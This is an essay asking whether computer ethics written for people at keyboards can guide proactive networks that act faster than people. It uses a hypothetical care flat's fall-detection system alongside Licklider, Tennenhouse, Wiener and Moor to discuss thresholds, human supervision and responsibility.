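# Whether ethics written for computer users can cover networks that act faster than people

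## Computers that wait for a user and networks that act unasked

Computer ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with computers and how people use them. Much of it advises a person at a machine, for example not to snoop in other people's files. Since about 2000, engineers have also worked on networks of sensors, processors and motors that monitor a building, a road or a body and change it without waiting for an instruction. In *Interactive to proactive*, Venter, Olivier and Britz argued that existing computer ethics gives no guidance for such networks, and they turned to medical ethics for help. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how such a network differs from a desktop computer.

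### Computing at a person's pace

The computer on a desk is interactive, meaning that it waits for a person's command and responds to it. This seems obvious now, but in 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had to argue for it. He described a general trying to direct a battle with the machines of the day. The general formulates his problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 47 seconds to calculate an answer and the general receives a twenty-foot sheet of numbers that only suggests a tactic worth simulating, days after the battle has ended.

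Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted a much closer partnership with two aims. The first was for computers to help formulate problems, when until then they had only solved problems that somebody had already stated in full. The second was for them to help with thinking that must happen in "real time", too quickly to wait a week for a result. In 1957 he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the evidence was thin.

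He proposed a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and the machine would do the routine work between decisions. People would also handle the very improbable situations for which the program had no routine.

Speed was already a problem in this scheme. A large computer of 1960 was too fast and too expensive to serve only one person, so Licklider proposed that many people share it. Cheaper hardware later removed the need to share. Venter and colleagues observe that a personal computer spends most of its processor time idle, waiting for the user to do something. In both arrangements, the person sets the pace. Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent, and he was willing to concede that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most things. He guessed that the partnership might last fifteen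 years, or ten, or five hundred.

### Tennenhouse's three moves

Forty years later, the computer scientist David Tennenhouse thought that research had stayed with Licklider's programme for too long. In a 2000 article, he proposed an agenda he called proactive computing. A proactive network links sensors, processors and actuators that observe and change their surroundings without waiting for a command.

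Tennenhouse began by predicting that the world would deploy eight billion or more computing nodes that year, against about 150 million new laptops, desktops and servers. Fewer than one new processor in fifty was the kind that a person sits in front of, and the rest mostly went inside other objects. The count supports his point that computer scientists were studying only a small part of computing. But it covers processors, not working networks, and Tennenhouse himself complained that a lack of connections had left embedded processors' data stranded.

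Tennenhouse's first move, "getting physical", was to couple computers to the world through sensors and actuators. A sensor turns a physical quantity such as temperature or movement into numbers, and an actuator turns numbers into a physical effect through a motor, valve or lock. A wrong figure from an office computer usually has no physical effect until somebody reads it and acts on it, but an actuator removes that step. Tennenhouse also imagined a less strict chain of command among the devices. A sensor that registered an event of interest might send a small program into the network to change what its neighbours were measuring, or even to redirect the servers that would once have controlled it.

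"Getting real" meant responding at faster-than-human speed, so that the delay between a system's input and its output is shorter than a person could achieve. Nothing in this definition requires intelligence. Anti-lock brakes meet it, and Tennenhouse noted that carmakers had already fielded them in very large numbers with surprisingly good results. He was asking for a general theory of such machines before they multiplied. (The mathematician Norbert Wiener had raised the moral side of machine speed as early as 1960.)

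The last move, "getting out", concerned people's role. A person in the loop takes part in each decision, while a person above the loop sets policy and supervises. Tennenhouse gave two reasons for moving people above the loop: some systems respond faster than people can, and there are too few people to attend to each of many thousands of nodes. Both reasons would hold even if the network's judgement were always worse than its owner's.

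Tennenhouse knew that robotics had made little progress in this direction. Some remotely supervised vehicles of the time needed more human effort than vehicles with a driver aboard, and he looked forward to when unmanned vehicles would outnumber their supervisors. He left how a supervisor should deal with a faster system as a research question, though he mentioned designs that guarantee only that behaviour stays within rough bounds known to be safe.

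### Why a closed loop is harder than a fast machine

As an engineer, Tennenhouse worried about more than speed. He wrote that the real step up in complexity comes because proactive computers will often close a feedback loop, in which the actuators influence the same environment that the sensors measure.

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which summarises the first chapter of a control engineering textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems, each of which influences the other. The basic loop runs from sensing to computation to actuation and back to sensing. A heater on a timer has no such loop, because it runs from six to eight in the morning whatever the room's temperature. Engineers call this arrangement open. A thermostat closes the loop, because the heat it turns on changes the next temperature it measures.

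A little arithmetic shows what can go wrong. Suppose a room is 4 degrees below its target, and at each step the controller changes the temperature by *k* times the error that the sensor has just measured. The next error is then:

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

With *k* at 0.5, the errors are 4, 2, 1, 0.5, and the room settles. With *k* at 1.5, they are 4, −2, 1, −0.5, so the room overshoots, becoming too warm and then too cold, but still settles. With *k* at 2.5, they are 4, −6, 9, −13.5, and each correction produces a bigger error than the last. In this toy case, the loop is stable only when *k* is between 0 and 2. Even when the errors grow, the sensor is accurate and the heating and cooling deliver exactly the output the controller specifies, so an engineer who tested each part separately would pass all of them.

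This is why closed loops have to be analysed as whole systems, including the room. FBSwiki lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback, along with sensor noise leaking into the system's behaviour and coupled parts becoming dependent on one another. Feedback also has a considerable benefit, since a closed loop can correct for disturbances that no designer foresaw, such as a window left open. Networks make the design problem worse. Tennenhouse pointed out that the delay in a traditional control loop is fixed, while the delay through a packet network varies, and that in a very large system some components may be unreachable at any moment. A controller that receives a reading late may correct an error that no longer exists.

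### Ubiquitous and autonomic computing

Proactive computing has two close relatives, and the names are easy to confuse.

Ubiquitous computing is the older idea. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Weiser (1991) described the computers his group was building at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, which were the size of notes, sheets of paper and blackboards. He wanted hundreds of them in a room, so ordinary that people would use them without noticing them. In his sketch of a future morning, a woman named Sal stirs in bed, her alarm clock asks "coffee?", and she mumbles yes. The clock has sensed something and spoken first, but no coffee is made until she answers. Tennenhouse treated his own subject as a neglected part of Weiser's, in which computers deal mainly with their environment and hardly at all with people.

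Weiser also reported systems that acted without asking the user first, such as doors that opened only to the right badge and appointment diaries that wrote themselves. The two ideas differ in whether a person or the system starts the action, and a single building can easily contain both.

Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, started from a complaint by their employer, IBM, that computing systems were becoming too complex for even skilled staff to install, tune and repair. They proposed systems that manage themselves under goals that an administrator sets. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. An autonomic computing system would configure, optimise, heal and protect itself, using a manager program that monitors a component, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes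 it. In their example, an accounting system installs an upgrade, tests it, detects faulty output and returns to the old version within minutes.

Like Tennenhouse's scheme, an autonomic system runs a closed loop supervised by a person, but its loop acts on the computers themselves. An autonomic accounting system may never affect anything outside its own server room, while an anti-lock brake acts on the world without maintaining itself. A large proactive network would probably need both abilities because, as Venter and colleagues explain, no single user could configure and maintain every embedded device by hand.

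### The care flat

Venter and colleagues cite research on "health smart homes", and an imaginary home of this kind serves as a running example here. An older woman lives alone in a care flat, where a network detects falls, controls the heating and the door lock, dispenses her medicine and calls for help. One night the network does the following.

1. At ten past two her wristband registers a sharp jolt. A radar unit in the bathroom ceiling registers no movement afterwards.
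2. A small computer in the hall cupboard combines the two readings into an estimate of how likely a fall is. The estimate exceeds a threshold that the care company chose when it installed the system.
3. Within a fraction of a second the computer turns on the lights, unlocks the front door for an ambulance crew and tells the dispenser to hold back her next dose, because that medicine causes drowsiness.
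4. A loudspeaker asks whether she needs help and allows thirty seconds for an answer. No answer comes, and the network calls a monitoring centre.
5. A draught pushes the unlocked door open. The hall cools, the temperature sensor registers the drop, and the heating comes on. The network's own action has changed what it senses next.

The devices in the flat act at different speeds. The lock opens before anyone could reach it, the loudspeaker waits long enough for a person to answer, and the heating takes most of an hour to make a difference. The nurse who entered the medicine schedule and the engineer who entered the threshold are above the loop, and may have done their part a year ago. The resident is in the loop only for those thirty seconds, when a word from her would stop the call, but by then the door has already unlocked.

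If she had only knocked the wristband off the bedside table and stayed asleep, the sensors would have registered the same jolt and the same lack of movement in the bathroom. The network would have unlocked her front door in the middle of the night, with nobody awake in the flat, under the same rule that would have let the ambulance crew in.

### What is in ordinary use

The question is practical even if no single product has all of these features, because several common systems already have different combinations of them.

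Automatic emergency braking is the clearest example of a system acting faster than a person. The car detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver has not. By the 2023 model year, it was one of a group of features that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, found on 91 to 94% of new vehicles in the United States. MITRE (2025) reported that cars with the feature had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes and 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside a car. Carmakers have an interest in such results, and *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* traces the data to a partnership between the manufacturers and the federal road-safety agency. The driver is still in the seat and does the rest of the driving.

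Insulin delivery is closer to the care flat. Health Tech World's *Artificial pancreas reaches 20,000 children in England* (2025) describes a hybrid closed-loop system, in which a sensor measures glucose continuously, an algorithm works out the dose and a pump delivers it. Each dose affects the next glucose reading, so the system forms a feedback loop through a child's body. *From surviving to thriving*, by NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments, puts uptake among children and young people with type 1 diabetes at 73%, up from 36%, on provisional audit figures from December 2025. A parent with a glucose meter could match any one of these adjustments, but no parent could keep making them day and night. The system's speed therefore matters less than its ability to act while everyone is asleep.

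Driverless taxis are a large-scale example of people working above the loop. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or about 43 cars for each assistant. Waymo is well past the point Tennenhouse described, at which vehicles outnumber supervisors. The assistants answer requests from the driving system rather than watching the cars continuously, and according to Waymo the system can reject their advice.

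It is harder to establish how far above the loop the remote assistants are. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that seven companies answered an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey and that, by his account, none disclosed how often remote staff step in. Markey's office added that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on the companies' claim that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. If assistants step in every few minutes, or if a car follows a bad instruction, people are in the loop more than the ratio of 43 to one suggests.

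Near the end of his article, Tennenhouse wrote that sensors everywhere would bring problems of intrusion, and that speed and the removal of people from the loop would raise questions of delegation, safety and accountability once computers had authority to make decisions for us. He called these problems important but left them outside the article's scope. He did ask that proactive systems keep a chain of evidence, so that an investigator could trace any piece of data back to the sensor that first recorded it. In the care flat, such a record would show the exact second of the jolt and the reading that led to the door being unlocked, but it would not settle whether the engineer, the care company or anyone else is responsible for where the threshold was set.

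## Ethics written for computer users, and the argument that it does not reach such networks

To judge the care company's threshold, one might start with the existing rules of computer ethics. Many of them belong to user-centred ethics, which consists of moral rules about what a person operating a computer should do with it. Venter and colleagues think such rules no longer apply once a network acts with nobody operating it. Applying an actual set of rules to the care flat is a simple way to see how far this is true.

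### Ten rules for a person at a keyboard

The Computer Ethics Institute's *The Ten Commandments for Computer Ethics* (1998) dates from 1992 and imitates the biblical commandments, opening every sentence with "Thou shalt" or "Thou shalt not". The 1998 copy comes from a Florida Atlantic University guide to internet etiquette, which offered the list as guidelines for users. The wording suits that purpose, since six of the ten contain the verb "use" and "thou" always refers to a single person, not a company or hospital.

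The table paraphrases each commandment and applies it to the night of the suspected fall.

| Commandment, in plain words | Whom it addresses | What it settles in the care flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not use a computer to harm people | Anyone using a computer | Rules out a relative locking her in by phone; leaves the threshold open |
| 2. Do not interfere with other people's computer work | Other users | Rules out jamming the sensors on purpose |
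| 3. Do not snoop in other people's files | Anyone who can open the files | Rules out browsing her movement records from curiosity |
| 4. Do not use a computer to steal | Anyone using a computer | Rules out working the lock in order to burgle the flat |
| 5. Do not use a computer to bear false witness | Anyone using a computer | Rules out altering the log after an accident |
| 6. Do not use or copy software without paying | Buyers and users of software | Nothing about that night |
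| 7. Do not use other people's computer resources without authorisation | Anyone using a computer | Rules out an intruder taking over the hall computer |
| 8. Do not appropriate other people's intellectual output | Anyone able to copy it | Nothing about that night |
| 9. Think about the social consequences of the program you write | Programmers | Obliges the programmer to think about the door, without settling when it should open |
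| 10. Use a computer with consideration and respect | Anyone using a computer | Suggests asking her before unlocking, if the care company counts as the user |

The list covers burglars, intruders and dishonest employees fairly well. But the network's ordinary operation involves none of these people, and most of the rules give little guidance on it.

A rule against harming people does not help the care company choose between two thresholds for detecting falls. If a resident falls twice a year, then over ten years the network would miss one of her 20 falls with the lower threshold, and it would unlock the door for no reason on 120 nights, leaving it open to anyone. With the higher threshold, it would miss five falls and unlock the door for no reason on ten nights. Either choice can hurt her, so either both break the rule or neither does. The company still has to decide whether catching four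 more falls is worth 110 more nights with an unlocked door.

Other commandments assume a person doing wrong, and the flat has no such person. An employee at the monitoring centre who reads the resident's records out of curiosity is snooping. But the bathroom radar records the resident's movements all day whether or not anybody reads the results, and it is unclear whether a rule about snooping applies to a recording that nobody opens. The rule against false witness is similarly hard to apply. When the wristband falls off the bedside table, the monitoring centre receives a report that the resident may have fallen. The report is false and may bring an ambulance, but nobody has lied. The rule against interfering with other people's computer work is also hard to apply to the sensor Tennenhouse imagined, which sends neighbouring sensors a program that changes what they measure.

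The ninth commandment differs from the rest because it addresses programmers, who can follow it before anyone runs the program. It applies to the care flat better than most of the others do, but it requires only thought. A programmer who spent a week thinking about frail people, burglars and ambulance crews would have complied whichever threshold she then recommended. Read strictly, it also covers only people who write programs. In the flat, an engineer typed in a number that the care company had chosen and a nurse entered a medicine schedule, and neither wrote any code.

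How the tenth rule applies depends largely on who counts as the user. If the care company is using the network, then it owes the resident consideration, and it could start by changing the order in which the network acts. At present the network unlocks the door and only afterwards asks whether she needs help. The company could have the loudspeaker ask first. Since an ambulance takes minutes to arrive, keeping the door locked for another thirty seconds would lose almost nothing. The rule can guide this new kind of decision, provided that somebody applies it months before the network has to act.

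### The argument, step by step

Venter and colleagues make their case in an undated extended abstract that cites nothing later than 2003. ETHICOMP (2005), a computing ethics conference, lists it among the abstracts for its meeting in Linköping, Sweden, that September. The catalogue entry for another conference paper, George and Duquenoy's *Online medical consultations* (2005), gives the meeting's theme as "Looking back to the future", which probably explains the abstract's subtitle, *Computer Ethics in the past and the future*.

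The abstract describes a longer paper but is visibly a draft. It repeats itself, has a row of question marks in place of a word, and lacks the promised "suitable examples". The argument about existing computer ethics therefore needs some reconstruction, but it seems to run as follows.

1. Existing computer ethics mostly guides a person who decides, at the moment of use, what to do with a computer.
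2. A proactive network has too many devices for a person to deal with one by one, so the devices configure themselves and select their own actions.
3. The network works without human supervision and can therefore act at faster-than-human speed.
4. When the network acts, then, no person is taking a decision that the existing rules could guide.
5. What the network does to people's surroundings can help or hurt them.
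6. So the existing rules miss decisions that help or hurt people.

The authors state the claims about numbers, supervision and harm outright. They only imply the opening claim about existing rules, mainly by describing ordinary computers as machines that people configure, maintain and use for personal reasons such as communicating, working or making money. They conclude from these claims that "chaos may ensue" if these systems go into service without ethical guidance, and they look to medical ethics for that guidance.

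They also complain that, after many years of debate, computer ethics still has no standard rules even for normal computer use. This is slightly inconsistent with the argument above, which assumes that rules exist but are the wrong kind. They probably mean that there are plenty of lists of rules but nobody has to follow any of them. Bynum (2000), in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, reports that the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, adopted a code of ethics in 1973 and had revised it twice by the early 1990s. The profession therefore did have written rules, though this code was only for the association's members.

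A more serious difficulty is that the paper uses the word "user" in two senses. The user of an ordinary computer configures it and gives it commands, while the users of a proactive network are the people it may help or hurt. In the care flat these are different people. The resident gives no commands, apart from the one word she might say to the loudspeaker, and the people who configured the network run no risk from an unlocked door. The double meaning helps to explain the appeal of medicine, where one person usually prescribes a treatment and another undergoes it. It also shows that the commandments were not written for someone in the resident's position. They address the person who acts as "thou" and mention the people who bear the consequences only as "other people".

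### Nobody at the keyboard, somebody above the loop

The claim about numbers is correct, but a person who cannot attend to each device can still make a decision that applies to all of them, and such a decision matters more in a large network. If the care company runs a thousand flats with the figures given above, choosing the lower threshold over the higher one catches about 400 more falls a year and opens about 11,000 more doors unnecessarily. One person sets that threshold for every flat, long before any of the falls, and ethics can guide that decision.

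The claim that these networks work without human supervision is harder to accept. Venter and colleagues take the idea of proactive computing from Tennenhouse, who described a move towards "human-supervised" computing and added "or even unsupervised" in brackets. He mostly placed people above the loop, as supervisors, but Venter and colleagues kept only the unsupervised case.

Venter and colleagues also reverse the order of Tennenhouse's reasoning. Tennenhouse treated speed as a reason to move people above the loop, while Venter and colleagues argue that the networks can be fast because they are unsupervised and no longer interactive. Tennenhouse's reasoning gives a designer grounds to remove people only from functions that are too quick or too numerous for them, so a nurse could still decide whether to hold back a dose. If the absence of people comes first, it applies to the whole network,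 including the parts that are slow enough for somebody to handle.

How much of the argument holds depends on what role people have in running the network. If nobody sets a policy for the network or looks at what it does, there is nobody for user-centred rules to guide, and the conclusion follows. If people are above the loop, setting policy or reviewing what the network does, there is still nobody making a decision at the moment harm occurs. But the conclusion then requires a further premise, that a moral rule can guide only decisions made at that moment. Few people accept this premise in other cases. A driver who parks on a hill and leaves the handbrake off is at fault for what her car hits, even if she is inside a shop when it starts to roll.

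Someone sympathetic to the argument could reply that the driver's case is easier than the engineer's. She can see the hill and the street below it, and she knows exactly what "put the handbrake on" requires. The engineer is setting a threshold that will apply for years, on nights he will never see. The outcome also depends on other people's choices, such as how sensitive the manufacturer made the wristband and which medicine the nurse entered. He may be willing to follow any rule he is given and still find nothing in the commandments about where to set the threshold.

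This answer seems right, but it changes the complaint. The original complaint was that the rules apply to nobody. The new one is that they could apply to the people above the loop but give them very little guidance on general settings that will apply to many future situations. Venter and colleagues may not mind the change, since they ask for ethical guidance in "the deployment and operation" of these systems, and people deploy networks. A better rule for designers and owners would not by itself settle whether they can carry the responsibility that users carried before.

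The rules might also be addressed to the machine. Venter and colleagues accept that applying Aristotle's ethics to equipment would mean ascribing virtues to it, and they find merit in this "potentially contentious" idea. At the same conference, Haviland (2005), in *‘The Machine Made Me Do It!’*, examined computer systems that support people's decisions and reported that few philosophers, and even fewer legal scholars, would count them as moral or legal agents, because they lack self-awareness, moral reasoning and other capacities that people regard as human. If that is correct, no one can instruct the lock in the flat to show consideration. An engineer can build a limit into the lock, but then the engineer, rather than the lock, follows the rule.

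### An older and wider computer ethics

The history of computer ethics raises an objection to the opening premise that the field mostly guides users. Bynum traces the field to the Second World War and to Norbert Wiener, who was helping to develop an anti-aircraft cannon. One part of the cannon tracked a fast warplane and calculated its likely path, then signalled another part to fire. In 1948 Wiener wrote that a very fast computing machine could control other equipment automatically, taking its input from photoelectric cells or thermometers and sending its output to motors. He added that he had recognised its potential for good and evil long before the bombing of Nagasaki. Wiener did not call his work computer ethics, but it began with a system that combined sensors, a processor and actuators and had nobody at a keyboard.

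The subject then developed little until the mid-1960s. In Bynum's account, it revived as people used computers to rob banks and governments used them to invade privacy. Donn Parker, who wrote about computer crime, headed the committee that drew up the Association for Computing Machinery's 1973 code. These early worries about crime and privacy may be why so many of the later commandments concern theft, snooping and unauthorised access.

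Even so, philosophers kept a wider definition. Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, defined the field as analyzing the nature and social impact of computer technology, and formulating and justifying policies for its ethical use. He explicitly included software and networks, and he wanted policies for societies as well as individuals. He thought a typical problem starts with a "policy vacuum", when computers make new actions possible and policies for them are missing or seem inadequate.

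People can seldom fill a vacuum by applying a theory mechanically, because the concepts involved are often unclear. Before deciding how to protect a computer program, for example, they have to decide whether it is an expression (traditionally protected by copyright), a process (protected by a patent) or an idea that nobody owns. The concept of a "user" is similarly unclear in the care flat. Moor scorned the idea of computer ethics as a fixed set of rules to varnish and hang on the wall. Seven years later, the Computer Ethics Institute produced a very similar set of rules.

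Moor also described an "invisibility factor", meaning that people may know what goes into a computer and what comes out but have little idea of what happens in between. Sometimes a wrongdoer exploits this. One programmer had a bank's computer pay the fractions of a cent left over from rounding into his own account, which the commandment against stealing covers.

It deals less well with what Moor called invisible programming values. The airline reservation service SABRE, which American Airlines promoted, sometimes suggested one of the company's own flights when a better flight was available. Even an honest programmer would have had to make value judgements, since somebody had to decide the order in which the flights appeared. The threshold in the care flat is a value of this kind. Setting it means judging how many nights with an unlocked door are worth one detected fall, and the resident has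 probably never heard of it.

Some of these values are invisible even to the programmers. Moor's example is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear power plant that had a serious accident in 1979. Its operators had trained on a simulator that could make one malfunction cause another but could not produce several unrelated malfunctions at once, which is what they faced in the accident. The dropped wristband shows a similar problem in a home. A jolt on the bedroom floor and an empty bathroom are unrelated and harmless, but together they satisfy the network's rule for a fall, and the person who wrote the rule may never have considered the combination.

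Moor also noted that some calculations are too long for any person to inspect, and that the military was using computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons. He warned that computers make mistakes and "there may not be time to confirm their assessment", but that deciding without them might be even more dangerous. Twenty years before the Linköping conference, a central text of computer ethics already discussed values that programmers had built in and results that people could not check in time.

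The wide definition remained in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* describes a narrow reading, in which philosophers apply traditional theories to the use of computers, and a broad one that also includes professional standards, law, public policy and corporate ethics. Another entry in the encyclopedia, *Computer and Information Ethics*, concerns the effects of information technology on matters such as family life, careers and democracy, whether or not the people affected use a computer. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven gave a keynote lecture on "the front loading of ethics" in design at ETHICOMP in 2005. A critic could fairly object that Venter and colleagues' opening premise describes one popular list better than it describes ETHICOMP, the conference they were writing for.

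They have a good reply, which is to accept the history and ask what guidance it contains. Moor ended his discussion of invisibility by saying that we must decide when to trust computers and when not to. That advice suits somebody who receives a computer's result and can decline to act on it. In his nuclear example, he describes computers helping people decide whether to launch, however little time they have. In the care flat, nobody reviews the estimate before it operates the lock, so nobody can decide whether to trust it until afterwards.

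A policy vacuum is simply a lack of guidance. If the flat's network is a proper subject for computer ethics, somebody in the field ought to work out a policy for it, but that does not mean anyone has. On this reading, Venter and colleagues have found one of Moor's vacuums, and their argument counts against the rules that existed in 2005 but not against the discipline.

*Ethics of Living Technology* does offer some guidance. It proposes design principles for proactive technology in the home, with particular attention to elderly people and early adopters. Its two goals are to make the technology personalised and consistent, which it acknowledges partly conflict. In the care flat, for example, a company could adjust the threshold for a resident who often drops her wristband, but a visiting nurse who knew how the network behaved in other flats could then no longer predict what it would do in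 this one. The article also recommends that designers make residents aware of what they can control. This guidance is more specific to a proactive home than anything in the commandments. It would help the resident most in the daytime, when she could learn that she can have the door rule changed, and hardly at all while she is asleep.

### New moral problems or old ones

Computer ethicists have long disagreed about whether computers create new moral problems, and the care flat can be used to support either side. In 1976, while teaching medical ethics, Walter Maner noticed that cases involving computers often raised new considerations. He defined computer ethics as the study of problems that computer technology had "aggravated, transformed or created". Only "created" implies a wholly new problem, since a problem that computers have aggravated existed before them.

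Deborah Johnson, whose 1985 textbook became the standard one, thought that computers raised "new versions of standard moral problems", such as those of ownership, power, privacy and responsibility, rather than wholly new ones. In 1999 she predicted that computer ethics would disappear as a separate subject once ordinary ethics had absorbed it. Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska also expected computer ethics to disappear as a branch of applied ethics, but because it would grow into a global ethic and supersede theories such as Kant's and Bentham's, which she regarded as local. Bynum, who reports all of these views, groups Maner and Górniak-Kocikowska with Wiener as thinkers who consider computing ethically revolutionary, and calls Johnson's position more conservative.

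Johnson's side can easily find precedents for the care flat. A farmer who lets a guard dog loose in the yard at night relies on something that senses visitors, reacts faster than he could and works while he sleeps. Existing ethics is enough to conclude that he should train the dog, put up a sign and pay for any damage it does. The comparison is weaker on scale and on how many people share in the decision. The farmer knows his dog, and its bad temper affects only one yard, whereas the care company's threshold operates in a thousand flats at once and interacts with settings that other people chose and that perhaps nobody has looked at together. It seems safe to say that the network has "aggravated" an existing moral problem, and defensible to say that it has "transformed" one, but it would take more to show that it has created a problem with no precedent.

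Venter and colleagues need to show only that existing rules for computer users give no useful answer, which could be true even of a very old problem. They are closer to Johnson than their alarm about chaos might suggest, because they expect well-known principles from another field to apply. They come closer to Maner only when they discuss autonomy, a person's right to decide what happens to her, which they think may be incompatible with machines that decide faster than people can.

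The philosopher Luciano Floridi held that ethics concerns how people construct a world as well as how they behave in the one they find. A person can therefore have the responsibilities of a host, a referee or the designer of a game, who arranges in advance what will happen to others. Floridi called this approach "proactive", using for people the word that Tennenhouse used for machines. It describes the engineer in the care flat much better than "computer user" does, because he is setting the conditions in which somebody else will live.

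On this view, the commandments were too narrow even before anyone built a proactive network. SABRE's programmers were already arranging other people's choices in the 1980s, yet the 1992 list gave them no guidance beyond a request to think about social consequences. But a travel agent who suspected that the first flight on the screen was a poor one could read down to the second before booking, whereas the resident of the care flat can object only after the network has unlocked her door.

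## Why speed matters: decisions made before a person can react

A late objection can still be useful. If the resident wakes a minute after the network has unlocked her door, she can lock it again, and on most nights nobody will have come in. If she sleeps until seven, it is a matter of luck whether anyone has. So the delay before she can object matters only relative to how long the harm takes to occur. Norbert Wiener based an argument on that comparison in 1960.

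### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by describing a popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People often took this to mean that a machine's owner can interfere at any time and change its policy. Wiener rejected this whole attitude, partly because machines can show originality, but his point about time would apply equally to a machine without originality.

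Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand every machine they build, but nothing guarantees that they will do so before the machine finishes its work. Within a limited range, a machine can outperform a person through speed and precision, without being more intelligent. People may work out what it did only long after it has stopped, when their criticism can no longer change anything. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of a machine has to keep pace with its performance. He compared this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver has reacted to what she sees.

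Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that could beat the man who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Such a program gives numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, then adjusts the weights based on past games. Wiener thought that this kind of programming leaves designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation the same year. The example supports Wiener's argument about understanding but not his argument about speed. Samuel may have lost some understanding of his program, but he could still study each position for as long as he liked before he moved.

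To stop a machine, a person needs both an off switch and enough information to know in time when to use it. Wiener explained this with a medical comparison. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but she cannot stand up because she cannot sense her body's position. Likewise, the owner of a very fast machine may have a switch within reach but not know when to press it until it is too late.

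Wiener added two stories. In the first, the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. In the second, a factory is programmed to produce as many bottles as possible, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This is an odd example for an argument about speed, since anyone in the factory could have counted the bottles, and the owner's problem was that news about sales reached him too slowly.

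Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to intervene before it is complete, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. A badly stated purpose is often tolerable in a slow machine because its owner can correct it as the machine runs, but the owner of a fast machine has to make all of those corrections in advance.

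Decisions made before a person can react put a heavier burden on the people who plan. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum quotes Wiener's opinion that the automatic factory would greatly increase the responsibility of planners and organisers, because it would let them do things they would never have thought of doing before.

It is much harder to say how anyone becomes "quite sure" of a purpose, and Wiener saw part of the difficulty. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. The machine would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, it may win by those rules and still lose everything that matters to the country. A care company has a milder version of this problem when it tests its fall detector on volunteers who drop onto mats in a laboratory, because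 they may not fall the way a frail woman does in her bathroom at night.

### The time a person has and the time a person needs

An inequality makes the point more exact. A person can prevent a harm only if:

time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time from first sign to irreversible harm

The "first sign" is the earliest evidence from which somebody could notice that something was going wrong. The time to act includes the time the action takes to work. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a good outcome, since a supervisor with an hour to spare may still be inattentive or choose badly. But if the condition is not met, no amount of care at the time will help.

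A car at 100 km/h travels about 27.8 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers about 42 metres before the brakes come on. A machine that reacts in 0.05 seconds cuts that distance to about 1.4 metres. If the brakes then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs another 48 metres to stop in either case.

Now suppose the obstacle is 60 metres away when it comes into view. Braking takes 48 metres, which leaves 12 metres, or about 0.4 seconds, in which to react. The machine stops with 10 metres to spare. The driver starts braking 18 metres from the obstacle and hits it at almost 80 km/h. At 100 metres, she would have stopped without help, and at 40 metres the machine would have hit it too. On these figures, the machine's faster reaction decides whether there is a crash only when the obstacle appears between about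 50 and 90 metres away. At shorter distances, it still reduces the force of the impact.

The condition can also fail when nothing happens quickly. Suppose 200 devices in a building each make one decision a minute, and a person needs 10 seconds to check a decision. She can check six of the 200 decisions made each minute, or 3%. Checking them all would take 34 people working without a pause. She might have time to stop any one of these decisions, but she will never look at most of them.

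How much this matters depends on the kind of fault. If she checks the devices in turn, she reaches each one about every 33 minutes. She will therefore catch a valve that makes the same mistake every minute within that time, provided she recognises the mistake. But she has a 97% chance of missing a mistake that happens once and cannot be undone. Having a program pick out the six most worrying decisions each minute would probably help, but somebody would have to decide what counts as worrying, which is a threshold much like the one in the care flat.

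### Speed, numbers and absence

The networks that Venter and colleagues describe act quickly, make many decisions and have no user, but some systems have only one of these features. A useful test of whether speed matters is to imagine slowing the system to a person's pace and ask whether the moral problem goes away.

| System | Faster than human? | Too many decisions to check? | Nobody using it at the time? | If it ran at a person's pace |
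|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No, though checking would be tedious | Usually | Almost nothing would change |
| Antilock brakes | Yes | Yes, within a single stop | No, the driver is pressing the pedal | They would stop working |
| Lock in the care flat | Yes | No, as the sum below shows | Yes, while the resident sleeps | An ambulance crew would lose nothing, and somebody could check first |

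A thermostat acts without its user, but few people find this troubling, because the user chose the temperature, the room warms and cools slowly, and a cold evening usually does no lasting damage. If a landlord had locked the thermostat at 14 degrees, she would have a serious complaint about who chose the setting, and the thermostat's speed would make no difference to it.

Speed alone does not exclude a machine from user-centred ethics. Antilock brakes act much too fast for a driver to supervise, but she has very little to object to, because they work only while she is braking and serve the purpose for which she pressed the pedal. She can also still follow the old rules for users, such as "Slow down near a school", and the brakes help her do it.

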